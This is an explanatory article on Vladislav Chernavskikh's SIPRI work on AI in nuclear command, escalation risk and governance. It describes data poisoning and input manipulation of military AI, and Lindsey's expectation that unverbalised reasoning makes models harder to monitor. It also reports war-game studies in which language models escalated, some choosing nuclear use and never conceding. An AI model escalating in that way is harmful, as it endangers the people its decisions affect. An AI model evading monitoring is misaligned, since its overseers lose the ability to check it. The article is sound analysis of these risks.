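# Vladislav Chernavskikh on AI in Nuclear Command and Strategic Stability

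## Chernavskikh's work and the nuclear concepts behind it

Vladislav Chernavskikh works on nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). SIPRI is an independent Swedish institute, founded in 1966, that uses open sources to study conflict, armaments and arms control. Between September 2024 and October 2025, Chernavskikh wrote one paper alone and three publications with colleagues on artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons. They cover AI inside nuclear weapon systems, AI in conventional forces that could push a crisis towards nuclear use, and the rules governments might adopt for both. SIPRI calls this whole field the AI–nuclear nexus.

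Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All nine are modernizing their nuclear forces and investing in military AI. As far as SIPRI's researchers can tell, none yet operates an autonomous nuclear weapon system. Most of the concern is therefore about software that helps people detect an attack, interpret it and decide how to respond.

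### Career and publications

Chernavskikh works in SIPRI's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme. According to SIPRI's staff profile, the job is to support research projects and help coordinate two outside partnerships. These are the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a group of research centres and think tanks, and the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, which Uppsala University set up in 2021. The profile still listed the title "research assistant" in February 2026, but the current title is probably "researcher", which appeared in SIPRI's author note on the June 2025 paper as of October 2026.

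Before SIPRI, Chernavskikh was a research associate at the Center for Energy and Security Studies in Moscow, and earlier a graduate research assistant at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, part of the Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California. Chernavskikh also interned at the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, holds master's degrees in non-proliferation from Middlebury and the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, and lists US–Russian arms control as a field of expertise. Chernavskikh's background is in arms control rather than computer science, and the publications rely on other people's work for their technical claims about AI.

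In December 2023, Chernavskikh and Wilfred Wan, director of SIPRI's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme, edited *Expanding Perspectives on Nuclear Disarmament*, a collection of working papers. They edited it for the Alva Myrdal Centre's working group on disarmament in policy and international law, which SIPRI chairs. Uppsala University's *Nuclear Disarmament in Policy and International Law* page lists the effects of new technology as one of four themes, but the collection was about disarmament as a whole. The programme's researchers briefed policymakers in Stockholm in January 2026 on nuclear escalation across several military domains, and SIPRI has also published a survey of AI in Chinese, Indian and US nuclear postures. SIPRI (2026) announced both in a newsletter, without naming anyone involved in either.

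The four publications on AI are these:

- September 2024: Chernavskikh (2024), in *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, asked how far recent advances in AI could enter nuclear forces, and what would drive or hinder their adoption. The German Federal Foreign Office funded the work.
- March 2025: Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, asked how existing governance efforts, most of which concern military AI in general, could help with the risks of AI in nuclear forces. Fei Su works in SIPRI's China and Asia Security Programme.
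- June 2025: Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025), in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, asked whether military AI outside nuclear weapon systems creates new risks of nuclear escalation, worsens old ones or changes the nature of escalation altogether. Jules Palayer was then a researcher in SIPRI's AI governance programme. The Carnegie Corporation of New York paid for this one.
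- October 2025: Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, asked how far states agree about the risks, what they mean by human control and which measures could follow. The colleagues are Lora Saalman and Chernavskikh, and the money came again from the German Federal Foreign Office.

Only the 2024 paper can be taken as a statement of Chernavskikh's own views, because the other three are joint work. Chernavskikh is the last of four authors on the longest of these, the October 2025 report.

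### What SIPRI had already published

SIPRI had covered this subject at length in 2020, before Chernavskikh took it up. In *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues examined the benefits and dangers of AI. They collected data on the nuclear-armed states' AI programmes and drew on workshops in Sweden, China, Sri Lanka and New York, where AI experts met specialists in arms control and nuclear strategy. Chernavskikh credits their report, among a handful of others, with identifying where AI could strengthen a nuclear force: early warning, surveillance, command systems, delivery vehicles, and conventional weapons able to strike nuclear ones. Su and colleagues also cite it for the claim that the mere perception of a rival's technological lead can raise the risk of escalation.

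The newer publications add three things. The first is an update on the technology. ChatGPT did not exist in 2020, and Chernavskikh argued in 2024 that the rapid progress of machine learning since then called for a fresh look, including at the practical obstacles to using it in nuclear forces. The second is conventional military AI, which Chernavskikh and Palayer then examined because they considered its influence on nuclear escalation "relatively underexplored". The third is governance, the subject of two publications written in response to a change in diplomacy. Several nuclear-armed states had by then promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions but had not settled what the promise required.

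These are not independent checks on the 2020 report. Saalman and Su helped write both that report and the October 2025 one, Vincent Boulanin commented on a draft of the latter, and Chernavskikh and Palayer take their definition of strategic stability from the 2020 report. Agreement among the SIPRI publications is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate research groups would be.

### From sensor to launch

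The decision on a nuclear response to an attack begins when satellites or ground-based radars detect what looks like a missile launch. Software identifies the object, works out its trajectory and passes the result to human operators, who have to judge whether the launch is real. Chernavskikh traces automation at this stage to the cold war, when the Soviet Union and the United States both used rule-based AI, meaning programs that follow rules their developers have written. Machine learning, by contrast, derives its own statistical patterns from data, which makes it more adaptable and harder to inspect.

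The standard example of a failure at the warning stage is from 1983, when the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko early-warning system malfunctioned and indicated an incoming attack by US intercontinental missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the alarm and chose not to report it as an attack.

If Petrov had passed the warning on, deliberation would have followed. Who takes part in deliberation varies by country. Chernavskikh and Palayer describe France, Russia and the United States as "sole authority" states, where the leader alone decides on a nuclear strike, while China may require a collective body's approval. In India, only the political council of the Nuclear Command Authority can authorize use, and a separate executive council gives it advice and information.

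Planners prepare nuclear options for leaders in peacetime. In the United States, Strategic Command and the combatant commands nominate and vet the targets, and the Secretary of Defense approves the plans. Much of what a president could order in a crisis therefore depends on analysis done long before, and an AI system that helped select targets would influence the decision even if no one used it during the crisis.

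Once the leader has decided, the order goes down the chain of command to the crews of missiles, submarines or aircraft. Some of the work at this stage is also already automated, including the secure transmission of launch orders and help with rapid targeting. The crews launch the weapon, and guidance systems steer it.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures and equipment that warn of an attack, support the decision on whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit the order. Governments define the term differently. Su and colleagues report that in China it refers mainly to software and applications for command-and-control systems, whereas the US definition includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision making and the direction and management of forces. Two governments could therefore promise to keep AI out of the same part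 of "NC3" but mean different things.

AI can influence a nuclear decision without being part of any nuclear system. Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 lists data on a ballistic missile launch among the circumstances that matter for nuclear use. It also calls for judgements about how critical a threat from conventional weapons is and how badly an attack has affected important state or military infrastructure. AI used on an ordinary battlefield can affect the information behind those judgements.

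### Deterrence, stability and escalation

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. This requires weapons that are hard to find or destroy, such as submarines and mobile missile launchers, and command links that still work after the attack. An attacker who could destroy enough of these would have little retaliation to fear.

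Counterforce means attacking an adversary's military forces, including its nuclear weapons and their command systems. Non-nuclear capabilities, such as precise conventional missiles and cyber operations, have counterforce potential if they can disable a launcher or a command post. So do the surveillance systems that find the targets. Much of the debate about AI concerns these systems, because submarines and mobile launchers rely on staying hidden to survive.

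A state that fears a counterforce strike can adopt launch on warning, a posture that allows it to launch its missiles after detecting an incoming attack but before the attack lands. This protects the missiles, but leaders may have only minutes to decide, and they must act on sensor data before any warhead has exploded to confirm the attack. The US government tends to use the term "launch under attack", meaning that several independent sensors have detected the attack. Su and colleagues call that term misleading because the American missiles would still leave before the first detonation.

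Which states have such a posture is partly disputed. Chernavskikh and Palayer name Russia and the United States, and contrast them with China and India, which have pledged not to use nuclear weapons first and typically store warheads apart from launchers in peacetime. Four months later, Su and colleagues, including Chernavskikh, described more uncertainty about China and India. The United States has claimed that China may be moving towards launch on warning, citing the expansion of its missile silos. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's rocket force, has put the country's reaction time at "within a few minutes". Some analysts see a similar shift in India, which now keeps Agni missiles in canisters that allow crews to fit the warheads in advance. This evidence does not prove that either country has changed its posture, but it weakens any argument that treats slow reaction in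 China or India as a fixed safeguard against false alarms.

Chernavskikh and Palayer define strategic stability as a situation in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first. Su and colleagues use a wider definition that requires both crisis stability, meaning no incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and arms race stability, meaning no incentive to build up a nuclear force. The choice of definition affects whether a development is judged to be destabilizing. Suppose a government digs new missile silos because it fears that a rival's AI-assisted surveillance has exposed its mobile launchers. Under the narrow definition, the silos may improve stability, since a government more confident that it can retaliate has less reason to fire early. Under the wider definition, the rival's surveillance has already harmed stability by giving the government a reason to build the silos.

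Nuclear escalation is the intensification or expansion of a conventional conflict until it ends in the use of nuclear weapons. Following the wider literature, Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish three kinds:

- Deliberate escalation is escalation that a state intends. A government on the point of losing a conventional war might use a nuclear weapon to halt the enemy's offensive.
- Inadvertent escalation is escalation that a state did not expect its own actions to cause, usually because it crossed a threshold that mattered to its rival. The United States uses the same early-warning satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. An enemy who disabled one to protect its conventional missiles could convince Washington that a nuclear strike was about to follow.
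- Accidental escalation results from mistaken or unauthorized actions, for instance if a crew fired a missile without a valid order.

Real cases can fit more than one of these categories. If Soviet leaders had believed the 1983 alarm and retaliated, they would have deliberately ordered a strike in response to an attack that did not exist. Errors by AI systems would often produce such mixed cases, in which everyone in the chain acts as intended but on wrong information.

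### How the publications reach their conclusions

All four publications rely mainly on open sources about programmes that governments keep secret. Chernavskikh wrote in 2024 that information on plans for AI in nuclear forces is "severely limited", and looked instead for clues in what governments reveal about AI in defence generally. For example, the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency plans to invest heavily in labelling data so that machine learning can analyse satellite images. This is good evidence that the US government wants automated image analysis, but weak evidence about nuclear targeting, which may or may not use the same images.

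The October 2025 report draws on a broader range of sources, with official statements, policy documents and scholarly writing from the nuclear-armed states. Its authors translated some of the Chinese material themselves, so readers who don't know Chinese can follow a debate they would otherwise miss. The report also describes what officials of non-nuclear-armed states said in closed meetings, but it doesn't name the speakers or their countries, so readers can't check those accounts.

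Chernavskikh and the co-authors ran no experiments or war games for these publications. When Chernavskikh and Palayer discuss language models that chose escalatory options in fictional crises, they rely on a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues. The SIPRI publications also give no probabilities. They describe routes by which AI could make nuclear use more likely, mostly with "may" and "could", so a reader cannot tell whether a given route would double the danger or barely change it. Better data might not be available to anyone. Su and colleagues point out that there have been too few nuclear crises to train an AI system on, and the same shortage leaves human analysts with very little data for calculating risk.

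## What could slow the use of AI inside nuclear weapon systems

Early-warning systems have contained AI for decades, and in a 2024 SIPRI paper Chernavskikh asked whether a newer, less predictable kind would also be added to nuclear weapon systems. He found plenty of interest among the nuclear-armed states, but also reasons to expect slow and partial adoption. These include problems with the technology itself, the difficulty of integrating it, and shortages of chips, data and industrial capacity.

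### Written rules and learned patterns

In a simplified example, a rule-based warning system might alert an operator whenever an infrared sensor detects a plume above a set temperature for longer than a set time. An engineer can read the rule, predict the response to any reading, and trace a mistake to the line of code that caused it. But people must keep updating the rules as circumstances change, and a predictable system can still be wrong. The Oko system, which produced the false alarm of 1983, did not use machine learning.

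In machine learning, developers supply many examples, such as sensor recordings labelled "launch" or "no launch", instead of writing rules. An algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels. The program then applies those parameters to new data. Deep learning, the method behind most recent progress, uses many layers of parameters and can capture patterns too complex for anyone to write as rules. But an engineer cannot tell from the parameters how the program will respond to a recording unlike the ones it was trained on.

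Foundation models are very large deep-learning models that developers train on broad collections of data and then adapt to particular tasks using much less data. They include the large language models behind ChatGPT and models for images, sound and video. Most use the transformer, a design that Google introduced in 2017. Their average performance improves predictably with more data and computing power, but improvement on any one question is not predictable.

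### Where governments were exploring advanced AI

Chernavskikh found that most of the AI activity was in surveillance, missile defence, submarine detection and decision support. India was planning 50 AI-enabled surveillance satellites as of December 2023. In June 2024, the US Defense Innovation Unit announced that it and the Navy had added commercial machine learning to existing underwater drones to detect threats, after only a year of development. Similar technology could expose submarines that carry nuclear weapons. The US Department of Defense set up Task Force Lima in 2023 to look for military uses of generative AI, and China was reportedly using Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, to improve combat simulations. A few projects, including Russia's Poseidon underwater vehicle, were for delivering nuclear weapons.

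In Chernavskikh's view, none of this amounted to a fully operational advanced capability. He considered integration neither inevitable nor likely to be widespread, and said it would "certainly not be ubiquitous". That prediction is modest because it would hold even if a state put machine learning only into its early-warning system, the case that would worry most people.

### Errors, opacity and tampering

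The first technical barrier is hallucination, in which a model confidently produces a false output that its training data doesn't support. A language model might report a troop movement that never happened, and an image model might classify a lorry as a missile launcher. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, points out that a model could also fail to detect a real attack.

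Opacity makes such errors harder to catch, because nobody can trace how a model with billions of parameters got from a given input to a given output. An officer with minutes to act must therefore decide largely on how much they trust the system. An officer who trusts it too little could dismiss a correct warning, while one who trusts it too much, a problem known as automation bias, could escalate without further checks.

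An adversary can also cause errors. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data, for instance so that the system learns to ignore launchers with a certain marking. In input manipulation, the attacker alters the data the system receives once it is in use. Hardening a model against such attacks often makes it worse at detecting new kinds of threat.

These flaws slow adoption only if governments take them seriously, and Chernavskikh gives some evidence that they do. Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defence secretary, said in November 2023 that most commercial systems based on language models were not yet mature enough to meet the department's principles. Researchers at Russia's defence ministry named opacity and poor controllability as major constraints on AI in the country's Strategic Rocket Forces, and Chinese experts had similar doubts about their own military's systems.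 But competition may override this caution. Saltini, who lists nearly the same defects, warns that one nuclear state's adoption of AI could make others feel compelled to match it.

### The arithmetic of a false alarm

A low error rate is not enough to make a missile-warning system trustworthy. The following illustrative calculation is the writer's own and uses invented figures.

Suppose a machine-learning classifier examines 1,000 harmless events a year that look something like a nuclear attack, such as space launches, missile tests and large fires. It mislabels one in 1,000 of them as an attack, and it would recognize 99 per cent of real attacks. Suppose also that a real attack happens once in 1,000 years on average. Over that period the classifier would examine a million harmless events and raise about 1,000 false alarms, against an expected 0.99 correct ones. The probability that a given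 alarm is real is therefore:

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.001

Although the classifier judges 99.9 per cent of harmless events correctly, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. If it raised a tenth as many false alarms, about one alarm in 100 would be real. For an alarm to be as likely true as false, the classifier could mislabel only one harmless event in a million.

Adding a second sensor can achieve the same improvement more easily. If a radar had the same error rates as the classifier and its mistakes were independent, both would raise a false alarm over the same harmless event only once in a million times, and an alarm from both would have about an even chance of being real. However, two classifiers trained on the same simulated attacks might make the same mistakes, and merging satellite and radar data in a single model removes the independent check. This supports Saltini's view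 that AI is most useful in narrow functions with built-in redundancy and oversight.

The result also depends on how likely an attack is. If officers in a severe crisis had good reason to think that one suspicious event in 1,000 was an attack, a single alarm from the original classifier would have an even chance of being real. They would be right to take it more seriously than in peacetime, although the classifier would be no better at telling an attack from a test flight.

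The same arithmetic applies to rule-based systems, but error rates are harder to establish for machine learning. Nobody has sensor recordings of a real nuclear missile attack, so the 99 per cent figure would have to come from simulations, and engineers could not inspect the learned rule to see whether it would hold outside them. Overall accuracy would be no guide either, because under the assumptions above, a program that never raised an alarm would be right 999,999 times in a million.

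### Reliability and opacity in 2026

AI models have improved a lot since Chernavskikh wrote, but the best ones still make simple mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers across the test, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

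The test consisted of questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Its pictures also showed everyday scenes. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested how models interpret satellite imagery, which is closer to military surveillance. It put 226 questions to each model three times. The most consistent model, Claude Opus 5.5, was right all three times on 193 questions (85 per cent), gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on 13, and was wrong every time on 20. An analyst who repeated each question would have noticed a problem with the 13 but not with the 20.

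People also make mistakes. *FlowBench* (2026) found GPT-6 Astra more accurate than human participants in every category of questions about distances and positions in real images, although the people and the models answered different sets of questions. On simulated images, people did better than all the untuned models. None of these studies tested a specialized missile-warning classifier, which could be far more reliable at its one task. They are better evidence about general-purpose models that might analyse images or summarize intelligence for commanders. The reliability of those models has improved but is still a problem.

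Opacity has been harder to overcome. Chernavskikh thought in 2024 that further research might solve it, but two of the leading teams in the field have since moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced this change at Google DeepMind. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar one at Anthropic, where the team now favours work that can improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. These changes of priority do not prove that a full explanation is impossible, but nuclear planners cannot expect one soon.

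Lindsey also expects monitoring models by reading what they write to become harder, because more of their reasoning now happens without being put into words. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. A decision-support system of this kind could give an officer a clear justification that leaves out what actually produced the recommendation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presented a method for translating a model's internal activity into text, which would be easier to read in a hurry than the more complex outputs of earlier tools. The officer would then have to trust the translation as well as the model.

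### Old equipment, missing data and deliberate ambiguity

Even a reliable model would have to work with nuclear systems that predate it. Chernavskikh expected that connecting foundation models to older military equipment would require extensive modifications, each of which could introduce errors. Militaries also tend to value durability and security above speed, so some experts expect nuclear forces to keep their rule-based systems.

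The shortage of past nuclear crises to learn from is harder to overcome, especially because few of them happened in a world like today's, with nine nuclear-armed states. A system trained to advise leaders in a crisis would have to extrapolate from a handful of cases, and no one could know whether the next crisis would follow the same pattern. Simulated crises could add examples, but a system trained on them might only repeat their designers' assumptions. Classified records could add detail, but secrecy would limit how many people could check what the system had learned.

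Ambiguity in nuclear doctrine could also mislead AI models. Governments deliberately leave some doubt about what would provoke them to use nuclear weapons, so that an adversary cannot safely act just short of that threshold. A model that learns from official statements might therefore mistake a vague threat for a firm commitment and warn of a nuclear response that the adversary never intended. It could just as easily miss a threshold that the adversary had left unstated.

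Better AI does not solve the problem of scarce data, because the missing examples are events that never took place, but money and staff can replace old equipment. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, quotes General Anthony Cotton's March 2025 testimony to the US Senate as commander of US Strategic Command. Cotton said that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and needed data scientists and advanced computing platforms to do so. He also saw opportunities to "bridge the gap" to using AI in the architecture of nuclear systems. The command in charge of US nuclear forces therefore treats the obstacles to integration as problems to work on rather than reasons to abstain.

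### Chips, data and industry

Chernavskikh's last group of barriers concerns resources. By the end of 2023, the United States had produced 109 foundation models, China 20 and the United Kingdom eight. According to a January 2021 study, the United States accounted for 39 per cent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain, and allied states and regions for another 53 per cent. China faced US export controls on chipmaking technology. Russia could not make sophisticated microelectronics. After the 2022 sanctions, it scaled back its national AI plans to focus first on building an industry that could make them.

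A state without these resources might give up on advanced AI in its nuclear forces, or it might rely on foreign models or components it could not fully inspect, which would expose it to the tampering described above. Chernavskikh therefore expected nuclear-armed states to want models they had developed and secured themselves.

These figures are out of date, and the number of models a country produces is a poor measure of how capable its best ones are. In *EarthRecord*, the Chinese model DeepSeek Flash answered 154 of the 226 questions correctly all three times, compared with 193 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93 for Claude Haiku 5.5, both American. One test can't rank countries, but it shows that capable models no longer come only from the United States. DeepSeek also lets others download many of its models, so a government can run one without paying to train its own. Saalman reports that China's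 military already uses DeepSeek's AI for non-combat support.

Access to chips depends on policies that can change quickly. In May 2025, the Trump administration revoked a January rule that had extended export controls on advanced chips and AI models. It also issued guidance on the risks of using certain Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend series, and of letting US chips train Chinese models. Russia's position may have changed since Chernavskikh described it in 2024.

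A shortage of the most advanced chips is probably the weakest of the barriers to using AI in early warning. According to the paper, militaries tend to use traditional machine learning, which needs much less computing power than foundation models, and Chernavskikh thought that even militaries' foundation models were unlikely to run on such chips. A shortage would therefore hold back a country's AI companies more than it would hold back a classifier for radar signals.

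### What China, India and the United States have integrated

By February 2026, Saalman had many more reports of AI in and around nuclear forces to draw on, though these vary widely in strength. According to the survey's summary, China "has integrated" precision guidance in the DF-26, a missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, but the detailed chapter contains only the weaker claim that AI would improve the missile's ability to hit moving ships. The table separates uses that Saalman's sources report from those they only suggest.

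| State | Reported uses | Suggested or possible uses |
|---|---|---|
| China | Object recognition on the Jilin-1 satellite; combat simulations | Guidance of the DF-26; decision aids in H-6N and H-20 bombers |
| India | Production of missiles, including the nuclear-capable Agni; faster image processing on Rafale aircraft | Control and monitoring systems on nuclear-powered or nuclear-armed vessels |
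| United States | Modelling and simulation of the nuclear stockpile; OpenAI models for scientists at the national laboratories | Upkeep and operation of B-52H bombers; several parts of NC3 |

Saalman found no explicit mention of AI in the US Trident II submarine-launched missile, and the land-based US Minuteman III does not learn or adapt as an AI system would. Chinese discussions of AI do not mention China's submarine-launched missiles either. China's Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on AI to predict the course of hypersonic glide vehicles, which is the closest any report comes to early warning.

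Jilin-1 reportedly identified small objects with 95 per cent precision. But precision, the share of detections that are correct, depends on how common the objects are in the images, as with the missile alarms. The same software would be less precise if it had to search a large, mostly empty area for a few mobile launchers.

The better-documented uses of AI are in factories, laboratories and image analysis, not close to the decision to launch. This fits the barriers Chernavskikh describes, since errors in those uses do less harm and data are more plentiful. But governments also have reasons to publicize AI that speeds up missile production and to conceal AI that assesses incoming missiles, so the public record might look much the same if the barriers had already failed.

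## How conventional military AI could lead to nuclear use

The central claim of Chernavskikh and Palayer's June 2025 paper is that AI in conventional forces could make nuclear war more likely even if governments kept AI out of their nuclear forces. They write that software could distort what leaders believe during a conventional war, and that increasingly autonomous conventional weapons could threaten an adversary's nuclear forces. Both risks are greater when conventional and nuclear forces overlap.

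### Entangled forces

Entanglement is the sharing of weapons, sensors or command systems between conventional and nuclear forces. Russia's Iskander system, for example, launches short-range missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. An enemy who sees a launcher leave its base cannot tell from that alone whether a conventional or nuclear attack is coming. The United States has early-warning satellites that serve both kinds of forces, and nuclear-capable stealth bombers that it also uses for conventional strikes on ships.

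This ambiguity predates AI, but Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that AI could make states more willing to attack entangled systems by making success look more likely. For example, a state might use AI in a cyberattack on a space system that serves both nuclear and conventional forces, and the victim might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. They give no example of a state that has done this.

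The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 showed how little time a state may have to resolve such ambiguity. India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming BrahMos carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues see this as a strong incentive for Pakistan to speed up its response with AI.

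The case is weaker evidence about AI itself. Su and colleagues write that the missiles had AI-based guidance and target recognition, but their source is a blog post from a Pakistani think tank. The warning time was short because the missiles were fast and the two countries are neighbours. Faster software would not have answered the adviser's question, because a missile's flight path does not reveal which warhead it carries.

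### How software can distort a decision

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are fighting a conventional war, and one moves its mobile missile launchers out of their garrisons. The other state's decision-support software could push its leaders towards escalation in several ways.

A descriptive system organizes what the sensors have detected. It might label the launchers "relocated" or "dispersed for launch", when either label would fit the same images. Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that wording, format and screen design can lead people to escalatory conclusions even when the software recommends nothing. They add that systems that communicate in ordinary language are so easy to use that operators may overestimate them.

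A predictive system estimates what will happen next. The paper distinguishes between puzzles, which more data can solve, such as where a ballistic missile will land, and mysteries, such as what another government intends. When an enemy moves its launchers, the movement looks the same whether it plans to fire them or hide them. The software can still estimate the probability that it plans to fire, and a leader who reads "80 per cent" might trust this guess about intentions as much as a calculation of a missile's trajectory.

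A prescriptive system recommends a response, such as a conventional strike on the launchers. If leaders can't see how it weighed the risk of nuclear retaliation, they can't tell whether it left something out. Automation bias is most dangerous at this point, and it can occur even with a transparent system, because people who fully understand the software may still lack the time to check its recommendation.

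Lack of time is a growing problem because speed is one of the main reasons militaries want these systems. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report that 20 people in a US Army corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the US–Israeli war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior US commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. A nuclear-armed state under attack at that pace would have less time to work out whether its nuclear forces were among the targets.

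There is little evidence on how soldiers respond to such software. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify a target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The cadets showed less automation bias than a comparable group of 702 people from the general public in nine countries. This suggests that military training may help, but the study could not show that training caused the difference, and a survey that took about 12 minutes is very unlike a nuclear crisis. But Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when their software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. More reliable AI could therefore make the remaining errors harder to catch.

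Chernavskikh and Palayer conclude that undermining the conditions people need to exercise judgement is a greater danger than removing people from the process. They point to Stanislav Petrov, who doubted the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Petrov knew that the alarm came from one warning system and could ask whether that system was at fault. If software had combined the alarm with other intelligence into a single high-confidence assessment, an officer in his position would have had the same authority to object but less reason to.

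People can also be wrong to distrust a machine. In 1988, the Aegis combat system on the US warship *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. Kahn and colleagues use the case to illustrate algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Human power to overrule a machine is therefore a safeguard only if the person has the time and information to judge when the machine is wrong.

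### The same false warning in two states

The danger of a false warning also depends on how quickly a state could act on it and how many people would have to agree. Suppose an AI system mistakes a salvo of conventional missiles for a nuclear attack, and two governments receive this warning.

The first government has a launch-on-warning posture, and its president alone can order a nuclear strike. The president must decide in the minutes before the reported missiles would land. Waiting would expose a false warning, but if the warning were correct, the country could lose its land-based missiles by waiting. If the president believed the software, that one person could start a nuclear war, and no one could recall the country's missiles after launch.

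The second government stores its warheads apart from its launchers and needs a council's approval to use them. Even if every member believed the warning, it could not retaliate before the salvo landed, and the conventional explosions would then reveal the mistake. However, the error could still make the crisis worse. The council might order crews to start fitting warheads as a precaution, and the enemy might detect this by satellite and take it for preparation for a first strike.

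States that give one leader sole authority over nuclear use don't always have a launch-on-warning posture. Chernavskikh and Palayer write that France's leader has sole authority, but that France has no launch-on-warning policy or capability. Giving the decision to a council offers less protection than the council's size suggests if all its members rely on the same AI assessment.

Russia and the United States are close to the first case. The paper puts China and India close to the second, but China's new silos make its place doubtful. A silo missile with its warhead fitted does not need the hours of preparation that make the second case safer. If China keeps its silo missiles in that condition, its leaders could face the same time pressure as in the first case, although they might still need collective approval.

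AI could also give leaders more time. Su and colleagues note that it could process sensor data faster and so detect an attack earlier. In a hypothetical attack where a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive, leaders would have four more minutes to decide if AI cut detection and analysis from six minutes to two. They would lose this gain if the enemy used AI to strike with less warning, or if their own military came to expect an answer four minutes sooner. AI could save almost no time in a case like the BrahMos strike.

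### Language models in simulated crises

Chernavskikh and Palayer misdescribe a 2024 study when they write, in support of their concern about decision-support systems, that large language models "often chose more escalatory options than human participants". The study had no human participants. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five language models in simulations where copies of the same model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 turns. They remarked that people in other war games tend to be more cautious, which may explain the error.

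All five models escalated to some extent, often suddenly, but nuclear strikes were rare except with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one. In a scenario that began without a conflict, nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions and about 7 per cent of GPT-4-Base's.

Another 2024 study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues), did compare models with people, giving the same fictional US–China crisis to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while the more capable GPT-4o did so for only nine. This partly supports the SIPRI paper's claim, but not for nuclear use, because the game had no nuclear options.

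*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, produced more alarming results. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides declared an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the declaration. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

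The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited strikes on military targets, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. A King's College London press release gave the 95 per cent figure for "threatening nuclear strikes", which understates the result, since every game included some kind of nuclear signalling. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

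All-out nuclear war was rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear action, and a rule that simulated accidents turned it into all-out war. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference.

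The rules of the game encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Threats of strategic attack didn't have their full effect on territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the models were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". Payne had no human players, so the results don't show how often people would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules.

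Models choose nuclear use much less often when researchers ask for a single recommendation. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios in many versions and asked each question five times. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use, but nuclear use alone never exceeded 1.9 per cent.

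Part of the difference is due to counting. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each, and a single nuclear strike was enough for a game to count. If each choice had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, the probability of at least one strike in a game of that length would be:

1 − 0.981³¹ ≈ 0.45

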